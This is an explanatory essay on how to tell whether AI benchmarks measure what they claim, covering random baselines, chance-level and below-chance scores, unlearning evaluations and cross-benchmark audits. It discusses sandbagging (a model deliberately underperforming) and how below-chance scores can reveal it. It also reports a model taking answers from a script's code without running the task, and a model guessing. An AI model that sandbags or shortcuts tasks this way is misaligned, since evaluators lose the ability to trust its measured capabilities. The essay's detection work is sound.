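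Some rules work only if their designer knows how the benchmark's tasks were generated. In one task from MLS-Bench, the agent has to write a method that infers from data which variables cause which others. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which the agent's method assumed that causes came before effects in the list of variables. The program that generated the data listed them in that order, and the score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. The method still had to find out which variables were connected, but it got the direction of each connection from the list.

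### A script that nearly matches frontier models

Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller gap between models and an unskilled program in ComtradeBench, a benchmark they helped build. An agent must download trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

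The models beat the script by only 0.7 points because the benchmark's scaffold performed nearly every step of the task. It retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The script has some competence, since its programmer gave it sensible rules. But its score shows that an agent could do well on this benchmark without a model that can decide what to do when something goes wrong.

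Separately, the scoring program checked the form of the submission and whether it agreed with the agent's own report, but not whether the records were correct. On one task, a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues then let the models make the decisions that the scaffold had been making, and compared the submitted records with the true ones. They tested seven models with and without each of these changes on a task with duplicate records. The table gives the results for four of them.

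| Model | Original scaffold, original scoring | Original scaffold, true records | Model decides, original scoring | Model decides, true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Fable-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical data, so better scoring could not distinguish between them. When the models made the decisions but the original scoring remained, Llama received more than half the marks for submissions that were entirely wrong. Both the scaffold and the scoring had to change to show how well each model had done the work.

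The repaired version also has a limitation, because models must now write out every cleaned record themselves. Llama fetched most of the data but scored zero because it submitted an empty file. Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero to trouble producing the submission rather than to bad decisions about the data.

### Simple explorers in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In 2025, the organisers released a preview with six games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared several agents on it, allowing each up to 4,000 actions per game. On the private games, a random agent completed six levels and a baseline built on a language model completed five. The language model therefore had no clear advantage over random play. The one-level difference doesn't show that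 it was worse, because its result comes from a single run, while the random agent's is the median of five.

The paper's own method did much better. It keeps a map of the game states it has reached and uses the map to find untried actions. In the official evaluation, it completed 12 levels on the private games and finished third. With eight hours to play, it completed a median of 16 levels.

Whether this explorer belongs in U depends on what the games are meant to measure. It has the relevant skill if they are meant to measure persistence in searching, but not if they are meant to measure working out a game's rules from a few observations. In the second case, its 12 levels are a lower bound on the floor, and the language model's five levels are well below what an agent can achieve without the skill.

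The full benchmark, released in March 2026, gives much less credit for levels finished through long searches. *Schema* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number used by a person playing for the first time. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If a person needs 50 actions to finish a level and an agent needs 1,000, the agent gets (50/1,000)², or 0.25%, of the credit for that level. Random play may still finish an easy level occasionally, but it will usually take so many actions that it gets almost no credit.

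This rule doesn't penalise an agent that repeats one useful action, since it may need no more actions than a person. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026), a preprint about an exploring agent, claims that all 25 public games can be won by unintelligent means, such as repeating a single action. Yet the paper's random baseline scored zero. If the claim is right, the public games resemble the invented game with six keys, where the winning strategy requires no thought but random play almost never finds it.

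The exploring agent in that preprint solved four of the 25 games and scored 0.21. The preprint says the public games can't measure how much intelligent exploration contributes, but it treats the gap over the random agent as a lower bound on that contribution. This doesn't follow, because if an agent can win the games without forming hypotheses, its lead may come from trying actions until one works, which might help much less in games that require understanding the rules.

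The benchmark also has 55 semi-private and 55 private games that its organisers don't release for general use. This makes it difficult to choose the best fixed action for each of those games in advance. We can therefore learn little from the public games about how well a fixed rule would do on the hidden ones.

Frontier models have improved greatly since the preview. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the full benchmark came out. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard scaffold. These percentages aren't comparable with the numbers of levels completed in the preview, because the games and the scoring have changed. To match 62.7%, a fixed rule would have to complete many levels of games that its designer had not seen,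 without using many more actions than a person. An unskilled strategy is therefore a much less plausible explanation for this score than for a high score on the public games.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different scaffold, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, and a random baseline near zero would not help decide which score better reflects the model's own ability.

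## What does it mean when a model scores at or below random?

A model that scores 25% on four-option questions has done no better than random guessing, but it doesn't necessarily lack the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may know the answers but write them in a form that the scoring program can't parse. The questions may also be unanswerable, or the answer key may be wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

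There are five common explanations for a chance-level score, and a different observation points to each.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Its answers are valid, other systems or people succeed under the same conditions, and its score stays at chance on more questions |
| The model breaks the answer format | Many of its answers are invalid, and its score rises when the format is simpler |
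| The tasks are impossible | Experts who see only what the model sees also fail, although the scoring program accepts correct answers |
| The scoring is faulty | The scoring program rejects answers known to be correct |
| The sample is too small | The confidence interval includes both chance and scores that would matter |

Unreadable answers can bring a score down to exactly chance. On a test with four options per question, a model that would get half the questions right scores 25% if the scoring program can't read half its answers. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at producing a data format such as JSON can appear incapable of many other tasks. Testers can check for this with a baseline that measures only the formatting skill, for example by giving the model the right answers and asking it to write them in JSON.

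A low score can also come from missing data. Fernandez and colleagues list three reasons why an agent in CogArena may score low on human behavioural patterns. The agent may not show the pattern, its session may end too early or vary too little for a test, or the agent may never receive the information the pattern depends on. Only the first is evidence about the agent, so they exclude patterns they couldn't test from the average instead of scoring them zero. Unfinished sessions still lose points elsewhere, which is how one model fell below the random agent.

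On a small test, a model with real ability often fails to score significantly above chance. With 20 four-option questions, random guessing gets nine or more right 4% of the time, so a model needs at least nine correct answers to beat chance at the 5% significance level. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets that many only about 40% of the time. On 200 questions, the same model would almost always score significantly above chance.

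### Illegal moves and bad moves

Games against a random player show how much the reason for a low score matters. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 language models each played 30 games as black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, a model can ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it fails three times to give a valid action or takes ten steps without moving. A draw counts as half a win, so evenly matched players average 50%.

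| Models | Lost by breaking instructions | Lost by checkmate | Drew | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 without special training in reasoning | 71.9% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| 15 with it | 24.4% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 45.4% |

The 29 models without reasoning training scored 13% on average, far below the 50% of an evenly matched player. But the random player checkmated them in fewer than 3% of games. Their average would be about 46% if only the games they finished were counted. Nobody knows how the other games would have ended, but the models lost most of them by failing to follow the interface's rules.

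Two models scored low for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% because it broke the instructions in 18 of its 30 games. It won seven of the other 12 and drew five. GPT-4o scored 48% and never broke the instructions, but it drew 27 games, most of them probably by reaching the move limit. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have been the better chess player despite its lower score.

Some scores rose when Kolasani and colleagues simplified the interface by putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move. o4-mini at low reasoning effort went from 73.3% to 96.7%, and Grok 3 Mini from 61.7% to 71.7%. Without any list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell to 36.7%, while o4-mini scored 86.7%, higher than in the original setup.

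Video games gave similar results. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests 13 models on six games, with and without a scaffold that describes the screen in text and keeps a memory of earlier moves. Without the scaffold, 40% of runs failed to beat random play, compared with 13.3% with it. In the tile-sliding game 2048, where random play averaged 100, three models scored between 45 and 70 without the scaffold and between 106 and 108 with it.

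These gains don't necessarily reveal skill that the models already had. Memory alone raised GPT-4o's 2048 score from 70 to 107, but that memory included advice written by o3, a stronger model, and 107 is within one standard deviation of random play. In the puzzle game Sokoban, random play scored zero, and so did GPT-4o, with or without the scaffold. The puzzles were solvable, since o3 scored eight with the scaffold. Lack of ability is therefore a more plausible explanation for GPT-4o's zero.

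Newer models still forfeit games, and the forfeit rate can depend heavily on the setup. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports results for Chinese chess in a sighted setting and in one that restricts what the model observes. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 1.1% of sighted trials through invalid or missing moves, and 93.8% of restricted ones. Qwen 3.7 Max forfeited only 3.4% of restricted trials. It won more sighted trials than most models, even though it forfeited 25.5% of them.

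Training can eliminate a model's forfeits even if the model still loses many games. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small model forfeited 121 of 160 board games before training and none of 154 afterwards. It lost 84 of those 154 games, all to stronger models.

### Losing to random with only legal moves

A model can also lose to random play when it has no way to make an illegal move. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a new strategy game, hexfolk, so that no model could have seen it in training. Two players expand across an island, and one wins by capturing the other's capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds. Before the test games, Lucca recorded his prediction that small language models would beat random play if they could choose only from a list of legal actions.

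Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B both lost most of their games to a random player. Llama won 10% of its 50 games, the random player won 74%, and the rest were drawn. Ministral won 2% and the random player won 94%. When the same models wrote their actions as free text, 98% of their decisions were invalid and they won no games.

The models evidently played hexfolk badly in the games with legal actions only, since most of the other explanations don't fit those games. The models made no invalid moves, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap with the random player's. The game wasn't impossible, since a program that follows a short list of rules beat random play in 98% of 200 games.

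Llama and Ministral failed to beat random play partly because they did too little. A turn can contain several actions, and a player finishes it by choosing "end turn". The random player usually chose other actions first, averaging 2.8 per turn, while Llama averaged 0.9 and Ministral 0.4. The two models left units at home and money unspent. But a version of Qwen with about 7 billion parameters took 2.7 actions per turn and still didn't beat random play, so short turns can't be the whole explanation.

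Lucca also tested whether the order of the options was to blame. A second copy of the Llama model, run locally, chose the first option 66% of the time in the original order and 62% of the time after he shuffled the list, compared with the 22% expected from random choice. Neither the Llama nor the Qwen model beat random play with the shuffled list.

A model with a bad habit can score below random play because it repeats the same mistake. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores the rationality of individual decisions in games with hidden information. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, random play scored 0.557, a Qwen model 0.107 and a Mistral model 0.158. The differences were too large to be luck, but they don't mean that the models knew the right moves and avoided them.

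Small models sometimes beat random play. In *RuleSmith* (2026), models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters won every game against a random player in another strategy game. The strategy advice in their prompts may have helped, though the games also differ.

### Stronger models and games where random play is good

The strongest models now easily beat random players in some games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against a random player but lost all ten against a program that searches ahead by simulating games. In those losses, the models made about ten moves per game on average. Rada and Lisý call beating a random player only a weak indicator of strategic competence, because random play seldom produces strong moves.

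Chess results have changed in a similar way. In *LLM CHESS*, o3 at medium effort won all 30 games against the random player, but the low-effort version was rated only about 758 against a chess engine. Saplin added in September 2025, in *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, that newer models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com.

In some games, however, even a perfect player can't do much better than random. If one player in rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, every strategy wins as often as it loses, so a model near chance may be playing as well as anyone could. *SocialGym* (2026) compares models with a random player in 18 games. The median model's rating was 205 points above random in games with hidden roles but only 10 above in a group that includes rock-paper-scissors. Two models fell clearly below random in that group, one by 97 points, which means an expected score of about 36%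 against the random player.

### Scores reliably below chance

On forced-choice questions, a very low score can be evidence of information about the answers. The probability that a guesser gets 10 or fewer right out of 100 four-option questions is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 10,

which is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,300. Someone with no information about the answers should get about 25 right. A score of 10 suggests that something is steering the responses away from the right options.

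Psychologists use this reasoning in symptom-validity testing, which looks for feigned or exaggerated symptoms. Loren Pankratz and colleagues described a forced-choice test for reported deafness in 1975, and others applied the approach to memory loss. An examiner might run 100 trials, playing a tone in one of two intervals each time and asking the patient which interval contained it. Someone who hears nothing has to guess and gets about 50 right. A guesser would get 35 or fewer right only 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the patient heard the tones and chose the wrong intervals.

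This test misses many people who fake symptoms, because anyone who answers at random will score about 50. Later memory tests therefore often set their cut-off above chance, at a score that most patients with real memory loss can reach.

With AI models, this inference requires two precautions. Every response has to be one of the options, because a model that gives unreadable answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 will average only 10 right. Testers also have to shuffle the options. If A is the right answer to only 10 of the 100 questions, a model that always answers A scores 10 without using the questions at all. Llama's preference for the first option in hexfolk shows that models can have such habits.

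If the testers have taken both precautions, a score well below chance has three main explanations:

- The error may be systematic. If someone shifted every letter in the answer key by one place, a model that knew all the answers would score zero. Checking a few answers by hand would reveal this.
- The questions may be misleading. On TruthfulQA, for example, a model that has learned a misconception will tend to choose it over the right answer. Its wrong answers would then cluster on the misconceptions, and it would repeat them when asked in other ways.
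- The model may be underperforming deliberately, which AI researchers call sandbagging. It would then answer questions about the same facts correctly in other settings, or its score would change with what it had been told about the consequences of a high score.

The information in a low score is easiest to recover when each question has two options, because reversing every answer raises accuracy from 10% to 90%. With four options, rejecting the model's choice and picking randomly among the other three raises accuracy from 10% to only 30%.

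A score far below chance can expose deliberate failure, as it can with patients who fake impairment, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. A model can fail deliberately by picking letters at random, which gets about 25% on four-option questions, the same as a model that can't answer any of them.

### When chance-level accuracy is the goal

Some safety researchers try to lower a model's score to chance. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released four-option questions on knowledge related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They also introduced a method of unlearning, which means training a model to lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. The table shows the accuracy of two models before and after unlearning, with MMLU as a check on general knowledge.

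| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

Only Zephyr's 24.9% is at chance after unlearning, although Li and colleagues describe all four scores as near random. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. With that many questions, the other three scores are each more than three standard deviations above 25%. The models may have kept some of the knowledge or used clues in the answer options.

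Even 25% might not be the right target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions didn't test dangerous knowledge. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer some of those 20. The paper's model started at 58%, so its expected score after perfect unlearning would be

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 30%.

A score of 25% could therefore mean that the model had also lost harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues found such losses with their own method, which greatly reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security.

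Because a model might keep knowledge that its answers don't reveal, they also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack on one question from each of the two areas also failed to extract the answer.

Later tests were more successful at recovering unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Since the retraining didn't supply the tested facts, most of that knowledge must still have been in the models.

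In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods on WMDP and a new biology dataset. Training the models on unrelated data restored almost all of their earlier performance. Sometimes rewording the questions or adding five worked examples raised accuracy more than tenfold without any retraining. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%. If those questions had four options, the model had scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, and missing knowledge alone wouldn't explain that.

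These results are for methods available in 2024, and newer ones may remove more knowledge. But researchers still use low accuracy as a measure of success. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports WMDP accuracy close to chance as a sign of strong forgetting, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) says WMDP accuracy reflects whether a model has "truly forgotten" the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the chance level as 25% but also treats lower accuracy as better. By that rule, a model that scored 10% would count as having forgotten more than one that scored 25%, even though it may have scored lower because it still knew which answers to avoid.

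## Which checks say more about what a benchmark measures?

A check is better evidence of what a benchmark measures than the gap between a model's score and the random baseline if a benchmark that measured the wrong thing would probably fail it. Different checks help rule out different explanations for a high score. For instance, new questions can help show whether a model memorised the answers, but they will repeat a flaw in wording if the same people write them in the same way.

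### Taking away the screenshots

Fernandez and colleagues ran a partial-input test on four CogArena tasks. The agent normally gets a screenshot of the page at every step, but here it got only the page's underlying text and a list of elements it could click or type in. Composite scores fell by between 31% and 53%, and the drop was statistically significant on three of the four tasks.

This is evidence that agents didn't do the experiments by reading the text and ignoring the pictures. The check also took little work, since it only meant rerunning existing tasks with one input switched off. A random baseline couldn't have provided the same evidence, because CogArena's random agent reads only the page text.

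The size of the fall is harder to interpret because every composite score includes points that the random agent also earns. A 53% fall would take a score of 58.6 down to 27.5, which is below the random agent's overall average of 31.3, so a fall of about half could mean that an agent had lost its whole lead over random. The composite also includes completion, so scores would drop if agents without screenshots gave up sooner, even if they did just as well on the trials they reached. Fernandez and colleagues add that the test shows how their scaffold uses the screenshots, not how the models could use them.

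A small fall would also have been ambiguous, because it could mean either that the task doesn't depend on the pictures or that the page text happens to describe them.

### Comparing groups that differ in one ability

The random agent makes a poor known group, but researchers could build better ones. To check a chess benchmark, for example, they could train one language model on increasing numbers of chess games and measure each version's playing strength against a chess engine. Benchmark scores should rise with playing strength, while scores on a history test should stay about the same. All the versions can read and follow instructions, so those skills are unlikely to explain the rise. This check takes much more work than running a random agent, and it can still mislead if the extra games mainly teach the model the benchmark's notation.

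Researchers also need evidence from outside the benchmark that the groups differ. If the groups are a model before and after unlearning, the main evidence that the model has lost the dangerous knowledge is usually its low WMDP score. Using the same score to show that WMDP measures that knowledge would be circular.

Comparing a strong model with weaker ones is easier but less informative. In CogArena, the more capable gpt-5.6-sol averaged 0.656 for human behavioural patterns, against 0.490 for the four cheaper models. It also completed more of the experiments, but beat the best cheaper model on only four of the ten tasks. A stronger model is usually better at many things, so its lead doesn't show which ability the tasks measure.

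### New questions

Researchers can test for contamination by writing new questions after a model's training has ended, or by rewriting old ones with different names and numbers. A model that memorised the answers should do worse on these questions than on the originals, while one that can solve the problems should do about as well.

The new questions also have to be as difficult as the old ones. One way to check is to test an older model whose training ended before either set existed. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the old questions and 46% on the new ones, while a newer model scores 80% and 68%. The new questions seem to be about 4 points harder, which leaves 8 points of the newer model's 12-point drop unexplained.

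Those 8 points may still be luck. With 500 old questions and 200 new ones, their standard error is about 5.6 points if the errors in the four scores are independent. With 1,000 questions in each set, it would be about 3 points, and the result would be fairly convincing. Writing that many good questions is expensive, and they stop being new once somebody publishes them.

Software can generate new questions with less effort. CogArena creates a different sequence of stimuli for each session of its randomised tasks, so a model can't memorise a fixed answer key. But a model can learn the patterns in a generator's output, as the video model trained on VSI-Bench's templates did, and testing it on new questions from the same generator wouldn't reveal this.

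### Reading transcripts

A transcript records an agent's messages and actions, so it can show how the agent reached its answer. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, give an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. One task was to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting script's code and never ran the scripts. In another transcript, a model that couldn't read a plot noticed that the data covered only two countries and decided to guess Colombia.

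Some evaluations use 100 million tokens or more per task, so people can't read every transcript in full. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan transcripts for four problems and rate each from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or more counted as a flag.

The scanning prompt gives 10% as an example threshold for guessing. A task should get at least a 2 if uninformed guessing would succeed that often, or if superficial clues would raise the success rate to that level. The instructions for human graders referred only to "meaningful pass rates", without a figure.

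A guesser has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, which is above the 10% threshold, and the scanners flagged most of the questions in GPQA. This matters little on a long test, because almost no guesser would score 40% on 200 such questions. The threshold is more useful for agent tasks, where readers may assume that the chance level is zero. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to write a program that outputs a single digit. A program that always prints the same digit has a 10% chance of passing, although one model tried this and failed.

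The table shows how the scanners compared with human graders on transcripts that Mohl and colleagues had not used to develop them.

| Problem | Problems GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 flags that were right | Problems Sonnet 4.6 found | Sonnet 4.6 flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task open to guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
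| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The scanners were good enough to suggest which transcripts people should read, but not to replace human review. Many of GPT-5.4's false alarms about broken tools came from CORE-Bench, which deliberately leaves software for the agent to install. The human grades are also an imperfect standard, because the graders often disagreed with each other about what counted as a problem. They could also see the scanners' ratings, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

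Finding no problems is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. If a share p of transcripts contains a problem and a reader notices a share s of those, the probability of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − ps)^n.

If a problem affects 5% of transcripts, the probability of finding no instance of it falls below 5% after 59 transcripts for a reader who recognizes every instance, and after 119 for one who misses half of them.

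Some problems don't appear in transcripts. When Mohl and colleagues secretly gave models the correct solutions, the transcripts seldom made this clear, and the models often worked through the task anyway. Transcripts also don't usually reveal faults in the scoring program. Reading them therefore works best for detecting guessing and visible cheating.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Even if every agent solves its tasks honestly, a benchmark meant to measure reasoning may measure knowledge instead. One way to check is to compare how models rank on many benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent evidence), and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do (discriminant evidence).

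In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". They then excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together and four with answer-format problems, and calculated rank correlations between the remaining 48.

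Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but those with different labels often did too, except for summarisation. Desai and colleagues therefore found convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often disagreed, and some correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative. The researchers don't conclude that those benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may cover several unrelated things.

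They also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested how well each model predicted held-back answers, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved prediction by 0.011 when one benchmark was about reasoning and the other about knowledge, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so they found no evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

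The method did separate refusal from over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The improvement was 0.062 for pairs that mixed the two, compared with 0.021 within refusal and 0.010 within over-refusal. This was an easy case, though, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and a single ability can't fit two opposite rankings.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a question format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Two reasoning benchmarks might therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice. Campbell and Fiske warned psychologists about this problem in 1959 and recommended measuring each trait by several methods to separate the effect of the trait from that of the method.

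The study also cast doubt on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Beating the one-in-three chance level on BBQ wouldn't distinguish fairness from good reasoning.

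Running all these benchmarks took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips. Developers of a new benchmark need much less computing time, because they can run some of the same models on their own questions and compare the results with the scores that Desai and colleagues released.

### Why a general factor gets in the way

Children's shoe sizes and reading scores are correlated because both increase with age. To see whether they are related in any other way, we have to compare children of the same age. Scores on different AI benchmarks can be correlated for a similar reason, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

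Suppose that 81% of the variation in every benchmark's scores comes from general ability. Any two benchmarks will then have a correlation of at least 0.81, even if they have nothing else in common. If two reasoning benchmarks also share half of the remaining 19%, their correlation is

0.81 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.905.

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would still correlate at 0.81. With 53 models, the standard error of a correlation that size is about 0.05, so researchers could easily miss the difference between 0.81 and 0.905. If they could remove general ability from the scores, the correlations would be 0 and 0.5, and the difference would be obvious.

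Desai and colleagues did not make this correction, and they acknowledge that general ability may explain many of the correlations. Their results therefore leave open whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure separate abilities that happen to improve together. But to make the correction, researchers usually have to estimate general ability from the benchmarks themselves. If most of those benchmarks involve reasoning, removing the general factor will remove much of the reasoning too.

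### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates to address this problem. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and included scores for 96 model configurations on each of 12 benchmarks. (A model with several reasoning settings counts more than once.) Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, are meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure anything the other eight don't, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

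The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying variables that could explain the correlations between scores. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting the scores for release date lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero.

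Zhu then checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor in the adjusted scores, counting only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size. A second factor had a value of 0.91, below the required 1.57, so the test did not support a separate economic factor.

For the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

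One test found a single factor, and the other found that three factors predict better than a single average. Both results can be right. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to explain a lot of shared variance to stand out from random data, but a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions by a small, reliable amount.

The predictive result also doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure something distinctive. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. The leaderboard seems to contain more than one dimension, but there is little evidence that one of them is economic.

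Both tests are easy to run because they need only published scores and release dates. A new benchmark could pass them and still be a poor guide to professional work, because the tests compare benchmarks only with one another. Checking whether a benchmark predicts professional work would require measuring how well the models do actual jobs.

### Auditing with edited questions

Correlations require scores from many models, but a perturbation audit can use just one model. The auditor makes some edits that change what a question is about and others that change only its layout or wording. If the benchmark works as intended, changing what a question is about should usually affect the score much more than changing its layout or wording. Correcting the spelling in the imaginary moral reasoning benchmark was an edit to wording only. Such audits need no new questions or human participants, but mistakes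 in the software can easily invalidate them.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small models:

- Their software changed the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program kept using the original questions. Scores didn't move, which could have passed for stability.
- One model got 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping. It looked almost perfectly fair, but the software had marked the stereotyped sentences as correct.
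- While repairing the audit, they introduced a new fault that made scores on another benchmark seem unaffected by changes in layout and wording.

None of these faults would have been visible in the published numbers. Li and colleagues therefore propose six conditions for treating an audit result as confirmatory:

1. The edits reach the scoring program, and it can read the answers.
2. The model's score on the original questions is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline.
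3. Changes in layout or wording have at least a small effect, so that the audit doesn't divide by a number close to zero.
4. The uncertainty estimate compares each question with its own edited versions.
5. The auditor states whether the edits ought to change the answers.
6. The auditor tests every repair to the scoring software.

None of the ten pairs of model and benchmark reached confirmatory status. No pair could satisfy the fifth and sixth conditions, which were still only proposals, but eight pairs also had other problems. Two had scores too close to the baseline, three had unsuitable edits or an unsuitable measure, and three relied on scoring programs that nobody had validated. The remaining two pairs, both on TruthfulQA, had no other obstacle.

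At least six of the ten pairs beat the baseline by the required margin, so that condition alone would have accepted most of them. It was still useful in one case, where Qwen-2.5-7B scored 34% on BBQ and chance was 33%. The model's score didn't change when the edits swapped people's demographic groups, which could mean that it was fair or that it was guessing.

On TruthfulQA, edits that changed a question's subject moved the two models' scores 13 and 8 times as much as changes in layout or wording did. These ratios measure only the size of the changes, so a model that switched to the wrong answers would also get a high ratio. Li and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether any of the benchmarks is valid.

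### A reporting table for CogArena

Authors can report several of these comparisons together, as the table does for CogArena's composite score and gemini-3-flash-preview, the best of the four cheaper models.

| Comparison | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 31.3 | Random key presses earn almost a third of the points |
| Best trivial agent | Missing: the only reference agent without a language model is the random one | None |
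| Partial input (no screenshots) | 31–53% below the usual score on four tasks | On three of the four, agents using this scaffold do worse without screenshots |
| Model | 58.6 | The model does more than press random keys |
| Human | 86, calculated mainly from other studies | The model falls short of someone who performs averagely and shows every expected pattern |

The human figure isn't a measured score. A real participant might miss some of the patterns in a single session and score below 86. The partial-input result would be easier to use if it were given in points, next to the chance level for the same four tasks.

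The most serious gap is the lack of a trivial agent that follows one fixed rule. In CogArena's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent always copies the agent's previous move, so an agent that always cooperated would face an opponent that kept cooperating. That agent would pass the test of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated, and earn nearly the maximum points, while ignoring the opponent's moves. The four models passed that test in every session with enough data. Random key presses rarely pass it, so the models have a large lead over the random agent but perhaps none over an agent that always cooperates.

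Other fixed rules might do well on other tasks. If the best trivial agent scored 45 overall, the model would lead agents without the relevant skills by at most 13.6 points, about half its 27.3-point lead over the random baseline.
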